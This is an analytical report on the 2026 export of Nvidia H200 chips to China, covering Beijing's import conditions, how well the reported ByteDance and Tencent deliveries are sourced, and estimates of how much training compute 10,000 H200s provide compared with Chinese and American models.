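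Huawei does well on interconnect. Nvidia's fastest link joins the eight H200s in a server and carries 450 GB/s in each direction per chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips at 400 GB/s each, and any of them can communicate with any other at full speed. A larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, was due in late 2026 with up to 8,192 chips and 1,000 GB/s per chip. That figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into a shared network, but data for a distant chip may have to pass through congested links. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this affects a training run.

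Programs for Nvidia's chips use the company's CUDA platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, was first released in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since tried to make switching easier. Wccftech reported that Huawei's CANN Next software and 950PR chip were attracting Chinese customers tired of the regulatory trouble involved in getting an H200.

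Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the quota of 200,000 H200s, though small beside an American data centre, would add the equivalent of 23% of Huawei's expected output that year. Leaving out Huawei's 950PR, which is poorly suited to training because of its slow memory, raises the share to about 40%.

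These comparisons use peak speeds, which favour Huawei if its software leaves its chips idle more than Nvidia's does. They also leave out AI chips from Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, but those companies compete with Huawei for the same scarce Chinese memory, so they could not easily have filled the gap.

### Why Beijing separated training from inference

The specifications partly explain the rule. The 950DT is much closer to the H200 in bandwidth, which matters most for generating text, than in arithmetic speed, which matters more for training. The 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's expected output, is built for processing prompts, the part of inference that slow memory affects least. Huawei was already making mostly inference chips because it could get memory for them.

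Specifications alone would not justify the rule for the 910C, which is closer to the H200 in 16-bit arithmetic (81%) than in bandwidth (67%). For that chip, the problem is more likely software and scale. In a large training run, one failing chip or faulty program can stop thousands of chips. In inference, a small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and serve its own users, so a fault interrupts only some requests. Engineers also adapt a finished model to a new chip once, whereas researchers keep changing their training code.

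Some evidence suggests that Chinese chips can also handle parts of training. A team that included Huawei carried out post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run, on DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro. The Shenzhen city government said the team used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This is an advance on the failed R2 run, but post-training usually takes much less computation than the main run, and 1,000 chips are far fewer than a frontier developer would use for it.

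The rule on public data fits the same split between training and inference. A model's main training run can use text from the internet, while a chatbot or shopping assistant handles what customers type into it. By keeping the H200 out of inference, Beijing also kept most personal data off American hardware. Under the terms as reported, developers who want to train on their users' conversations would not be allowed to do so on these chips.

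### Beijing's competing aims

Chinese officials knew from the start that they had no substitute for the H200. In December 2025 they called Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to emergency meetings and asked how many H200s they needed. Liu's *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies* described the H200 as a chip "for which China currently has no alternatives". Officials then kept the chip out for half a year, which suggests that they gave more weight to protecting the domestic industry, at least until the shortage worsened.

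The July terms served both that aim and the laboratories' need for chips. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, published by MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes the same compromise after the January approvals. It notes that smaller companies with less urgent needs were already moving to domestic suppliers. MERICS analyst Wendy Chang called the purchases "a reality check" for China's chipmaking ambitions.

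The analysts in Feng's article called the easing a "middle-ground solution" that would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers developed better products. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, said domestic chips were unlikely to fill the country's computing gap in the near term. Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, also thought Beijing was trying to import just enough chips. It said the cap would stop Nvidia from crowding out Chinese training chips but leave Chinese laboratories with far less computing power than their American rivals. It added that Trump could claim a win while Beijing conceded little, and that it would not treat the plan as settled until the chips were paid for and delivered.

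FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, reached much the same conclusion about Beijing's intentions, calling the imports a reversible measure that bought time for a switch to Chinese hardware. This weakens the Trump administration's argument that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. A company that trains on H200s keeps using CUDA, but it must also adapt each finished model to Chinese chips before offering it to the public. If Washington or Beijing then stopped the imports, the company would keep its models and its service would continue running.

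Security is the hardest aim to assess. Beijing has said American chips could pose a cybersecurity risk, and the ban on sensitive data is consistent with that. But the weights of a frontier model are among the most valuable things a Chinese AI company owns, and training puts them on the H200 from the first day. Officials who believed that Nvidia's chips could leak data would probably not have reserved them for training, though they may have thought the risk real but tolerable inside a closed training cluster. The cap and the requirement to explain why a Chinese chip is inadequate make more sense as protection for domestic chipmakers, because neither makes an imported chip safer.

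James argued in August that the easing had come "too late for Nvidia", since Chinese chips were cornering the market. This is convincing as a judgement on Nvidia's sales. Even the full 200,000 chips would bring in about a ninth of the $50 billion that Huang had expected the Chinese market to be worth in 2026, and the rules kept Nvidia out of inference altogether. But Beijing was limiting those sales more than Chinese developers' preferences were. Developers had asked for more than twice as many H200s as Beijing was considering, and Epoch AI observes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

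### Kimi K3 and the training explanation

Kimi K3, one of the best Chinese models, is a good test of whether Chinese laboratories needed Nvidia's chips for training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in mid-July 2026, about a week after The Information's report. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Moonshot trained it on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that Alibaba supplied through its cloud business. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied that they were H200s but did not deny supplying the cluster.

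The US government alleges that Moonshot had even better hardware. It says the company bought Blackwell systems and rented computing power from foreign clouds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Moonshot had also used Nvidia chips for earlier models. Its team said in November 2025 that it worked with H800s, the slowed-down chips Nvidia had once designed for China (zhangxinyue, 2025). The accounts disagree about which chips trained K3, but they all say the chips were Nvidia's, which supports the training explanation.

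K3 also weakens the idea that Chinese laboratories could not build a frontier model without Beijing's permission to import H200s. Nvidia had delivered no H200s under licence by the middle of May, and the American official in charge of the licences said in the week of K3's release that hardly any had shipped. If the chips were H200s, they almost certainly reached the cluster by another route, such as smuggling or a data centre outside mainland China. FDD notes that the US Justice Department arrested two men in December 2025 in an investigation of a Houston ring that allegedly smuggled H200s to Chinese companies.

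Better methods had also made up for some of the missing chips. Moonshot says two changes to K3's architecture let it get about 2.5 times as much out of its training computation as the previous model, K2. Bank of America analysts quoted by Tom's Hardware concluded that Chinese developers could still make large advances despite their limited computing power. The July quota is therefore better understood as relief for companies that were already training on Nvidia's chips, since it would have let them do more of that training legally and in China. The 200,000 chips would make ten clusters of 20,000, the size of Moonshot's, to be shared among at least three companies.

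### Kessler's testimony of 14 July

Six days after The Information's report, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the first official confirmation that any H200s had shipped. "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that his answer covered both mainland China and Hong Kong. Kessler described "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents" and called the quantity "trivial".

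Kessler was there to discuss his budget. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), does not mention the H200, so the remarks came during the hearing. He said the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of the H200 applications and their status. According to FDD, he also said that the department had screened the buyers and refused some orders, and that buyers had to accept inspections, but he did not say whether any had taken place. His prepared statement suggests that inspections would be hard, because the bureau had 25 enforcement officials abroad to cover every country and every controlled product. He was asking for money to raise that number to 65.

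Reuters reported on the day of the hearing that three more Chinese firms, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, had received licences to buy advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" in negotiations with China.

"Very few" is imprecise. Even 20,000 chips would have been less than 3% of the about 750,000 that Washington had licensed by May. Kessler's answer excluded smuggled chips, which no licence covers, and his "equivalents" could include AMD's MI325X. He did not say who had received the H200s or when. Because US rules treat Hong Kong and the mainland as one destination, it is also unclear from his answer whether any H200s had cleared Chinese customs.

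## August 2026: what the Financial Times reported and how well it is supported

Kessler told Congress in July that a few H200s had shipped, but did not say who had received them. Five weeks later, on 18 August, Zijing Wu of the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips in recent weeks, and that Beijing had let them into mainland China. These may not be the chips Kessler meant, since "recent weeks" could begin before or after his testimony.

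### Who supplied each claim

Wu relied mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The first Reuters alert, by Tanna, cites them for the deliveries and for the prospect that a few other Chinese technology groups would soon get approval for similar amounts. A longer Reuters summary also cites them for the chips' entry into the mainland.

The sourcing of the other claims is less clear. The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland*, a South Korean retelling, cites "sources" for Beijing's reason for the easing and "a source" for the news about Lenovo's orders. 信報's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, from a Hong Kong business newspaper, also cites sources for the size of Nvidia's stock. These sources could be the same two people or others.

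| Claim in the report of 18 August | Who supplied it | Other evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s | Two people with knowledge of the matter | Kessler confirmed "very few" shipments in July but named no buyers |
| The chips entered mainland China | The same two people | None; Kessler's answer also covered Hong Kong |
| A few other groups could soon get similar shipments | The same two people | The Information reported in July that Beijing planned to let several companies buy |
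| Beijing wants to help leading developers train frontier models | Unnamed sources | The Information's July report gave the same purpose |
| Washington allows each company up to 100,000 | Not specified in the retellings | Conflicts with the 75,000 that Reuters reported in May |
| Beijing wants most of the chips kept outside the mainland | Not specified; one source described the difficulty of using them in Hong Kong | Reports since January that Beijing was protecting domestic chipmakers |
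| Nvidia has about 500,000 H200s in stock | Unnamed sources | Reuters reported 700,000 in December 2025 |
| Lenovo and other partners reopened orders | One source | Lenovo confirmed in May that it could sell H200s in China |

Only two items in the table, Kessler's testimony and Lenovo's statement in May, come from people or companies speaking on the record, and neither concerns ByteDance or Tencent. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia did not immediately respond to the news agency's request for comment.

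The evidence for each delivery might come from only one of the two sources, because someone at ByteDance would know what ByteDance had received but not necessarily what Tencent had. The evidence is also weaker for Tencent, because in July The Information had named ByteDance, but apparently not Tencent, among the companies that could expect permission.

It is also odd that two companies with different needs reportedly received the same round number of chips. Officials probably set a standard allocation of 10,000, and Wu's sources may have been quoting the size of the approval rather than the number of chips that had arrived. If all 20,000 arrived, they cost about $540 million at the reported price of $27,000 each, or 0.7% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April.

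### Mainland China or Hong Kong

Retellings of the report disagreed about where the 20,000 chips were. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* said they could go only as far as Hong Kong and run only there. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* was less certain, but also doubted that they had reached the mainland. Moon and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* placed them on the mainland.

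Moon and Tom's Hardware read the report correctly. *Beijing allowed ByteDance and Tencent to each receive about 10,000 Nvidia H200*, an entry on the news aggregator Techmeme, describes the chips as arriving at the companies' "mainland China facilities", and the Reuters summary opens by describing small batches entering mainland China.

The confusion may come from Reuters leaving out the word "most". According to its summary, Beijing wanted the companies "to keep the hardware outside mainland China", which seems to include the chips that had just arrived. Goel wrote "most of these chips", referring to the much larger number that Washington had licensed. The Asia Business Daily also distinguishes a limited quantity for the mainland from additional chips that companies could ship to Hong Kong and use there.

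Wu's sources could still have been wrong about the location. Trade figures would be a poor check because a chip that arrives in Hong Kong may stay there or continue to Shenzhen. More than half of China's chip imports pass through Hong Kong, about $124 billion worth between January and May 2026, according to The Next Web.

"We are in a dilemma," one of Wu's sources said of the Hong Kong option. Everyone needed the chips, the source explained, but had trouble finding ways to use them in Hong Kong, which is short of data centres. The "we" suggests that the source worked for one of the companies affected. The source also hoped that Beijing would gradually relax its controls, which would make little sense if companies could already bring in as many chips as they wanted.

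### An allowance of 75,000 or 100,000

Wu put the American allowance at up to 100,000 H200s per company. Two earlier reports had put it at 75,000. Bloomberg's came in March, when officials were still considering a cap, and Reuters' came in May, after the Commerce Department had approved about ten buyers. The Next Web pointed out the conflict and noted that no source had documented a change.

The US government could have raised the cap over the summer, as it was still issuing licences in July, to three more Chinese firms. Someone could also have rounded up to get the higher figure, or confused the cap with a company's order. Outsiders cannot check, because the Commerce Department gave Congress its list of applications in confidence. Until someone documents an increase, 75,000 is the better-supported figure, because two news organisations reported it separately.

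The choice of cap makes little difference to the August deliveries, since 10,000 chips would be 13% of each company's allowance under the lower cap and 10% under the higher one. It matters more for how many chips could follow, because ten companies could buy 750,000 under the lower cap and a million under the higher one.

ByteDance and Tencent had Beijing's permission to bring only a small part of this 100,000 allowance into the mainland. Some coverage nevertheless treated the allowance as already sold. BGR took the figure to mean that Nvidia could "finally expand into another market".

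### The Lenovo notice and Nvidia's stock

Lenovo is one of several Nvidia partners that sell AI servers combining Nvidia's chips with central processors and networking equipment. According to Wu's source, some of these partners, including Lenovo, told Chinese customers in the week before the report that they could again order products containing the H200. TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia’s H200 Chips Begin Reaching Chinese Tech Giants* dates Beijing's permission for some companies to July. It is therefore plausible that officials approved the first purchases in July, the chips arrived over the following weeks, and the partners began taking orders again in mid-August.

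The notice is easier to check than the deliveries, because many customers would have received it. But it mainly shows that Lenovo expected more approvals. The NDRC still had to approve each purchase, so Lenovo could accept an order without knowing whether it could fill it. Its customers had been in a similar position since May, when Lenovo had an American licence to sell the chips but none had arrived.

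Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers, which was 25 times the number reportedly delivered. A shortage of finished chips therefore cannot explain why each company got only 10,000. The 500,000 figure is compatible with the 700,000 that Reuters reported in December but does not confirm it, because Nvidia had since restarted production and may have sold some of the older stock elsewhere.

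### Reactions to the report

The boldest headlines and opening lines presented the deliveries as a turning point. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) said Beijing had "finally blinked" and called the deliveries "the first meaningful thaw". Tom's Hardware wrote more cautiously that they "would mark" the first meaningful movement of H200s into the mainland since Trump approved the exports. The Next Web called 20,000 chips "no longer trivial" but "not much of a market either".

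The Next Web's assessment is the best supported. Beijing had hardly given way, since it kept Nvidia out of inference and limited the quantities. Calling the deliveries the "first" also needs a qualification, because Moonshot may already have trained Kimi K3 on H200s, and Kessler's testimony shows that at least a few chips had left under licence before mid-July. If Wu's sources were right, the real change was that an approval from Beijing had led to a delivery. January's conditional clearance covered many more chips but had led to no deliveries by May.

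### What Reuters added in November

Reuters published its own reporting in early November, which AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Three people familiar with the matter said China had let in some H200s in recent months, and one of them said several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Beijing had not approved imports in large volumes.

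The Reuters story supports some of Wu's claims more than others. Three people say the chips entered the mainland, the point on which the August retellings disagreed. Only one gives the amount, but it is close to Wu's figure, which again suggests a standard allocation. Nobody in the story identifies the recipients. They could be ByteDance and Tencent, but they could also include another major internet company, such as Alibaba.

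Reuters' source for the 10,000 figure could also have been one of the two people who spoke to Wu, or could have repeated a number that had been in the news since August. The dates don't match exactly. "The past few months" before November includes September and October, so the source may have been describing later deliveries to other companies.

Three people also told Reuters that small quantities of chips had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they gave no numbers. An H200 in a mainland data centre therefore does not prove that the NDRC approved its import. The most important claim in Wu's report is that Beijing chose to admit the chips, and the three people who described China as allowing chips in are better evidence for it than any sighting of the hardware would be.

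Reuters asked the NDRC, the industry ministry, Nvidia, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek for comment, and none responded. Their silence is hard to interpret, because a company that had received H200s would have little to gain from saying so while Beijing was urging it to buy Chinese chips and members of Congress were trying to stop the sales. To fully confirm Wu's report, a named official or one of the two companies would have to say who received the chips and how many, or someone would have to produce the import or delivery records.

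### Tencent's earnings calls

In its second-quarter results, published in August, Tencent wrote that it had "substantially stepped up our procurement of compute". It did not specify which chips, and the quarter ended on 30 June, probably before the reported deliveries. On 12 August, six days before Wu's report, executives told analysts that capital spending would go first to training large models and supplying computing power for inference, according to a summary in 新浪科技's *全文|腾讯Q2业绩会实录* (2026). Both statements are as consistent with buying Huawei chips as with buying H200s.

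The next call, on 18 November, came two days after Washington issued new restrictions on Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected the restrictions to delay the company's next Hunyuan model and told analysts that the change "sets everyone back in China" (quoted in Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). According to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), Tencent had been releasing a major version about every two months, and the market had expected the next one around the end of the year.

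Lau also said that Chinese companies had less advanced computing power available, whether they rented it abroad or built their own data centres (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*). Inference was less of a problem. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company could run it on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

In the answers that 郑 and 卫夕指北 reported, neither executive mentioned H200 deliveries. Their remarks match the purpose Wu described, since Tencent had enough Chinese chips for inference but was short of advanced ones for training. They also suggest that any H200s Tencent had received were too few to make up for the computing power it expected to lose abroad. But Lau could have given the same answers if Tencent had received none.

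Tencent's accounts don't help either. The company reported capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan for the third quarter, up 527% from a year earlier. At the reported price of 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight H200s, 10,000 chips would cost about 1.9 billion yuan, or 2.3% of that total. Even if Tencent had booked the whole purchase in that quarter, an outsider could not have distinguished it from the rest of the spending.

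## What 10,000 H200 chips can train

ByteDance and Tencent have not said what they are training on the H200s, but the chips' speed limits what either company could do with a batch of 10,000. The amount of arithmetic in a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in a real run. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The H200's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If 10,000 chips run for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation, the result is:

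10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The utilisation and the 90 days are assumptions. The table shows how the result changes with utilisation and the type of arithmetic. The last column uses 10²⁶ FLOP because California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than that.

| Arithmetic | Utilisation | Compute in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
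| 16-bit | 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 293 days |
| 16-bit | 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 390 days |
| 16-bit | 20% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 585 days |
| 8-bit | 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 146 days |
| 8-bit | 20% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 292 days |

Llama 3.1 is a good check on the 40% because Meta trained it on H100s, which have the same arithmetic speed as the H200. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports utilisation of 38% to 43% in 16-bit arithmetic on up to 16,384 chips, so 40% is realistic for a well-run cluster of 10,000. Those percentages exclude time when the cluster was stopped. Over 54 days Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, but still kept the chips training more than 90% of the time. Losing a tenth of the 90 days would lower the result for 10,000 H200s to 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

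The doubling from 8-bit arithmetic is harder to achieve. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications in its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the main run at 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. Based on the model's size and the amount of training text, I estimate that the run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 35% of what the chips could do at their 16-bit peak but only 17% at their 8-bit peak. DeepSeek therefore got slightly less work out of each chip in 8-bit arithmetic than Meta did in 16-bit, although V3's design also requires more traffic between chips. At DeepSeek's speed, 10,000 H200s would do 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so the table's figure of 6.2 × 10²⁵ is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

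### From arithmetic to the size of a model

A common approximation relates training compute to the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The chips perform about two operations per parameter to predict each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published.

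Only "active" parameters count, meaning those that the model uses for a given token. Most large Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which divide their parameters into many groups and send each token through a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion are active at a time. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the H200 batch allows:

3.08 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 100 billion) ≈ 51 trillion tokens

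Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A company with that much text could train a model with about 140 billion active parameters.

Developers can also train a larger model on less text. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training costs, considers 60 or 120 tokens per active parameter the best ratio for a mixture of experts that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time, in a forum reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. At those ratios, the 10,000 chips could train a model with 210 to 290 billion active parameters, or about 1.7 to 2.3 trillion in total. For comparison, DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. ByteDance and Tencent would probably train a smaller model for longer, because a model with fewer active parameters is cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users.

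### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers pretraining, the main run on a large body of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which takes additional computation and can make a large difference. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model in pretraining but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3.

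Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, because memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can generate practice answers. A company could generate the answers on Chinese chips and use the H200s only to adjust the parameters, but it would then have to keep copying the updated model from the H200s to the Chinese chips.

Experiments and failed runs also take time. Researchers test designs and data mixtures on smaller models before committing thousands of chips to one run, and they have to go back to an earlier version if a run becomes unstable. DeepSeek's well-known cost figure for V3 covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments, according to its report. If ByteDance kept half of its H200s for experiments, the 90-day run would take 180 days on the other half.

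The calculation also assumes that all 10,000 chips work on one model. A typical link between servers carries about 50 GB/s per chip, a ninth of the speed inside a server. Engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside each server, but all 1,250 servers still have to combine their results over the network at every step. If a company spread its chips over different buildings as deliveries arrived, the largest run it could do efficiently would be smaller. Nobody has reported whether either company's H200s are in one place.

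### Chinese and American training runs

A run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is very large by the standards of Chinese models released in 2025. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula. The largest Qwen3 model, with 22 billion active parameters, comes to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H200s could repeat Kimi K2's pretraining in nine days and the largest Qwen3 model's in two weeks.

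Chinese developers were training models on larger clusters by 2026. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips, twice as many as ByteDance or Tencent received. If those chips were H200s and ran for 90 days, they could have done about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Even if each chip was half as fast as an H200, the cluster would have had 2.5 times the peak speed of the August batch.

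American companies usually keep their training compute secret. But on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and "in many cases they used considerably less". The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that backslashN cited.

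The 90-day run on 10,000 H200s would reach almost a third of Kaplan's upper limit. Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, made after the announcement, is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter. The formula gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H200s about seven months. On this estimate, a Chinese company with one batch of H200s could match the computation behind some of the best American models of early 2026, but the run would be slow and would occupy the whole batch.

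Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, so some may be larger. Nesov thinks the top models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10²⁶, and uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a working figure for Fable 5.0. Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

| Model | Training compute | Relative to 10,000 H200s for 90 days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.1 times | Formula and Moonshot's figures |
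| Qwen3, largest model (2025) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.15 times | Formula and Alibaba's figures |
| Claude Opus 4 models | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 times | Formula and Nesov's guess |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ FLOP | under 3.3 times | Anthropic's statement |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (2026) | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 times | Nesov's working figure |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 times | Epoch AI's estimate |

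The outside estimates may be too high. McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated the computing power used to train Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and Nesov himself had put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs before the announcement. If outsiders have overestimated other American models in the same way, the gap between those models and what the H200 batch can train is smaller than the table shows.

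Equal computation would not guarantee an equally good model. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A Chinese developer with less efficient methods would need more than 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match an Opus 4 model. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower their threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP, because a threshold of 10²⁶ can exclude capable models. A training run on the 10,000 H200s would pass the lower threshold in 29 days.

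### The two companies' other computing power

ByteDance and Tencent already had many Nvidia chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that each ordered about 230,000 in 2024, including H20s, the Financial Times reported that December. If all were H20s, each company's purchases had the combined arithmetic speed of about 34,000 H200s. Another 10,000 H200s would then be a substantial addition, equal to 29% of its 2024 purchases by speed. They would also be easier to use for training than the 67,000 H20s needed to match their speed, which would have far more traffic between them.

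Both companies also had access to faster chips abroad. In March 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 36,000 Blackwell B200s in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. A B200 is roughly as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as the B300, which the Institute for Progress rates at 2.25 H200s, so the Malaysian cluster would equal about 81,000 H200s. ByteDance was considering another 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, and had leased H100 servers from Aolani since February 2025.

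Tencent's known capacity abroad is smaller. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that it had secured much of a 15,000-chip Blackwell cluster in Osaka run by the Japanese firm Datasection. The 6,000 newer chips that Tencent is to use in Indonesia through Nscale would add the equivalent of 13,500 H200s if they are Blackwells.

| Computing power | Chips | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
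| Reported delivery to each company, summer 2026 | 10,000 H200s | 10,000 |
| Each company's Nvidia orders in 2024 | about 230,000 | about 34,000 if all were H20s |
| ByteDance in Malaysia (planned) | about 36,000 B200s | about 81,000 |
| ByteDance in Indonesia (under consideration) | over 7,000 B200s | about 16,000 |
| Tencent in Osaka (shared with other customers) | 15,000 Blackwells | up to 34,000 |
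| Tencent in Indonesia (planned) | 6,000 newer chips | about 13,500 if Blackwells |

Most of these figures come from unnamed sources, and it is unclear how much of the planned capacity was running by August. ByteDance wanted the Malaysian chips partly to serve customers outside China, so it could not use all of them for training. But if ByteDance used only an eighth of the cluster's time for training, it could do as much arithmetic as with all 10,000 H200s.

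Renting chips abroad had become "a crucial workaround" for Chinese developers who wanted to train the best models, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), another Reuters story. Washington restricted that rented capacity in November, which made the H200s more valuable to both companies because it cannot cut off access to chips on the mainland as easily.

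Tencent released a new model, Hy4, in early November and says it ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a public leaderboard (腾讯, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公布*, 2026). If the H200s arrived in late July or August, Tencent would hardly have had time to install them, pretrain a large model for 90 days and then refine it. It probably did most of Hy4's pretraining on other chips, though the H200s could have helped with the later stages.

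The purchase was tiny compared with the companies' budgets. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that ByteDance had raised its planned capital spending for the year from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion (about $30 billion). By September the company was considering $70 billion, according to *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (鞭牛士Bianews, 2026). The $270 million that 10,000 H200s would cost is 0.9% of the May budget and 0.4% of the September figure. ByteDance had spent about 85 billion yuan on Nvidia's chips in 2025, roughly 45 times the cost of the H200 batch, according to South China Morning Post figures cited in *AI Daily* (de Sa-Mota, 2025).

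Tencent spent 166.2 billion yuan on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, 179% more than a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). The H200s would be about 1.1% of that. In the third quarter it also paid about 86 billion yuan in advance for computing power, according to a calculation from its cash flow in 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). Some of this capacity is for other companies, since Tencent's revenue from renting out AI chips grew more than 30% that quarter.

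Beijing's import limit kept both purchases small, so the low cost says little about how useful the chips were.

### Beside the largest data centres

At 700 watts each, 10,000 H200s draw 7 megawatts (MW). The ordinary processors, network cards and fans in the servers also use power. Nvidia's own eight-chip H200 server uses up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 1,250 servers needed to hold 10,000 chips would use up to about 13 MW, not counting the data center's cooling.

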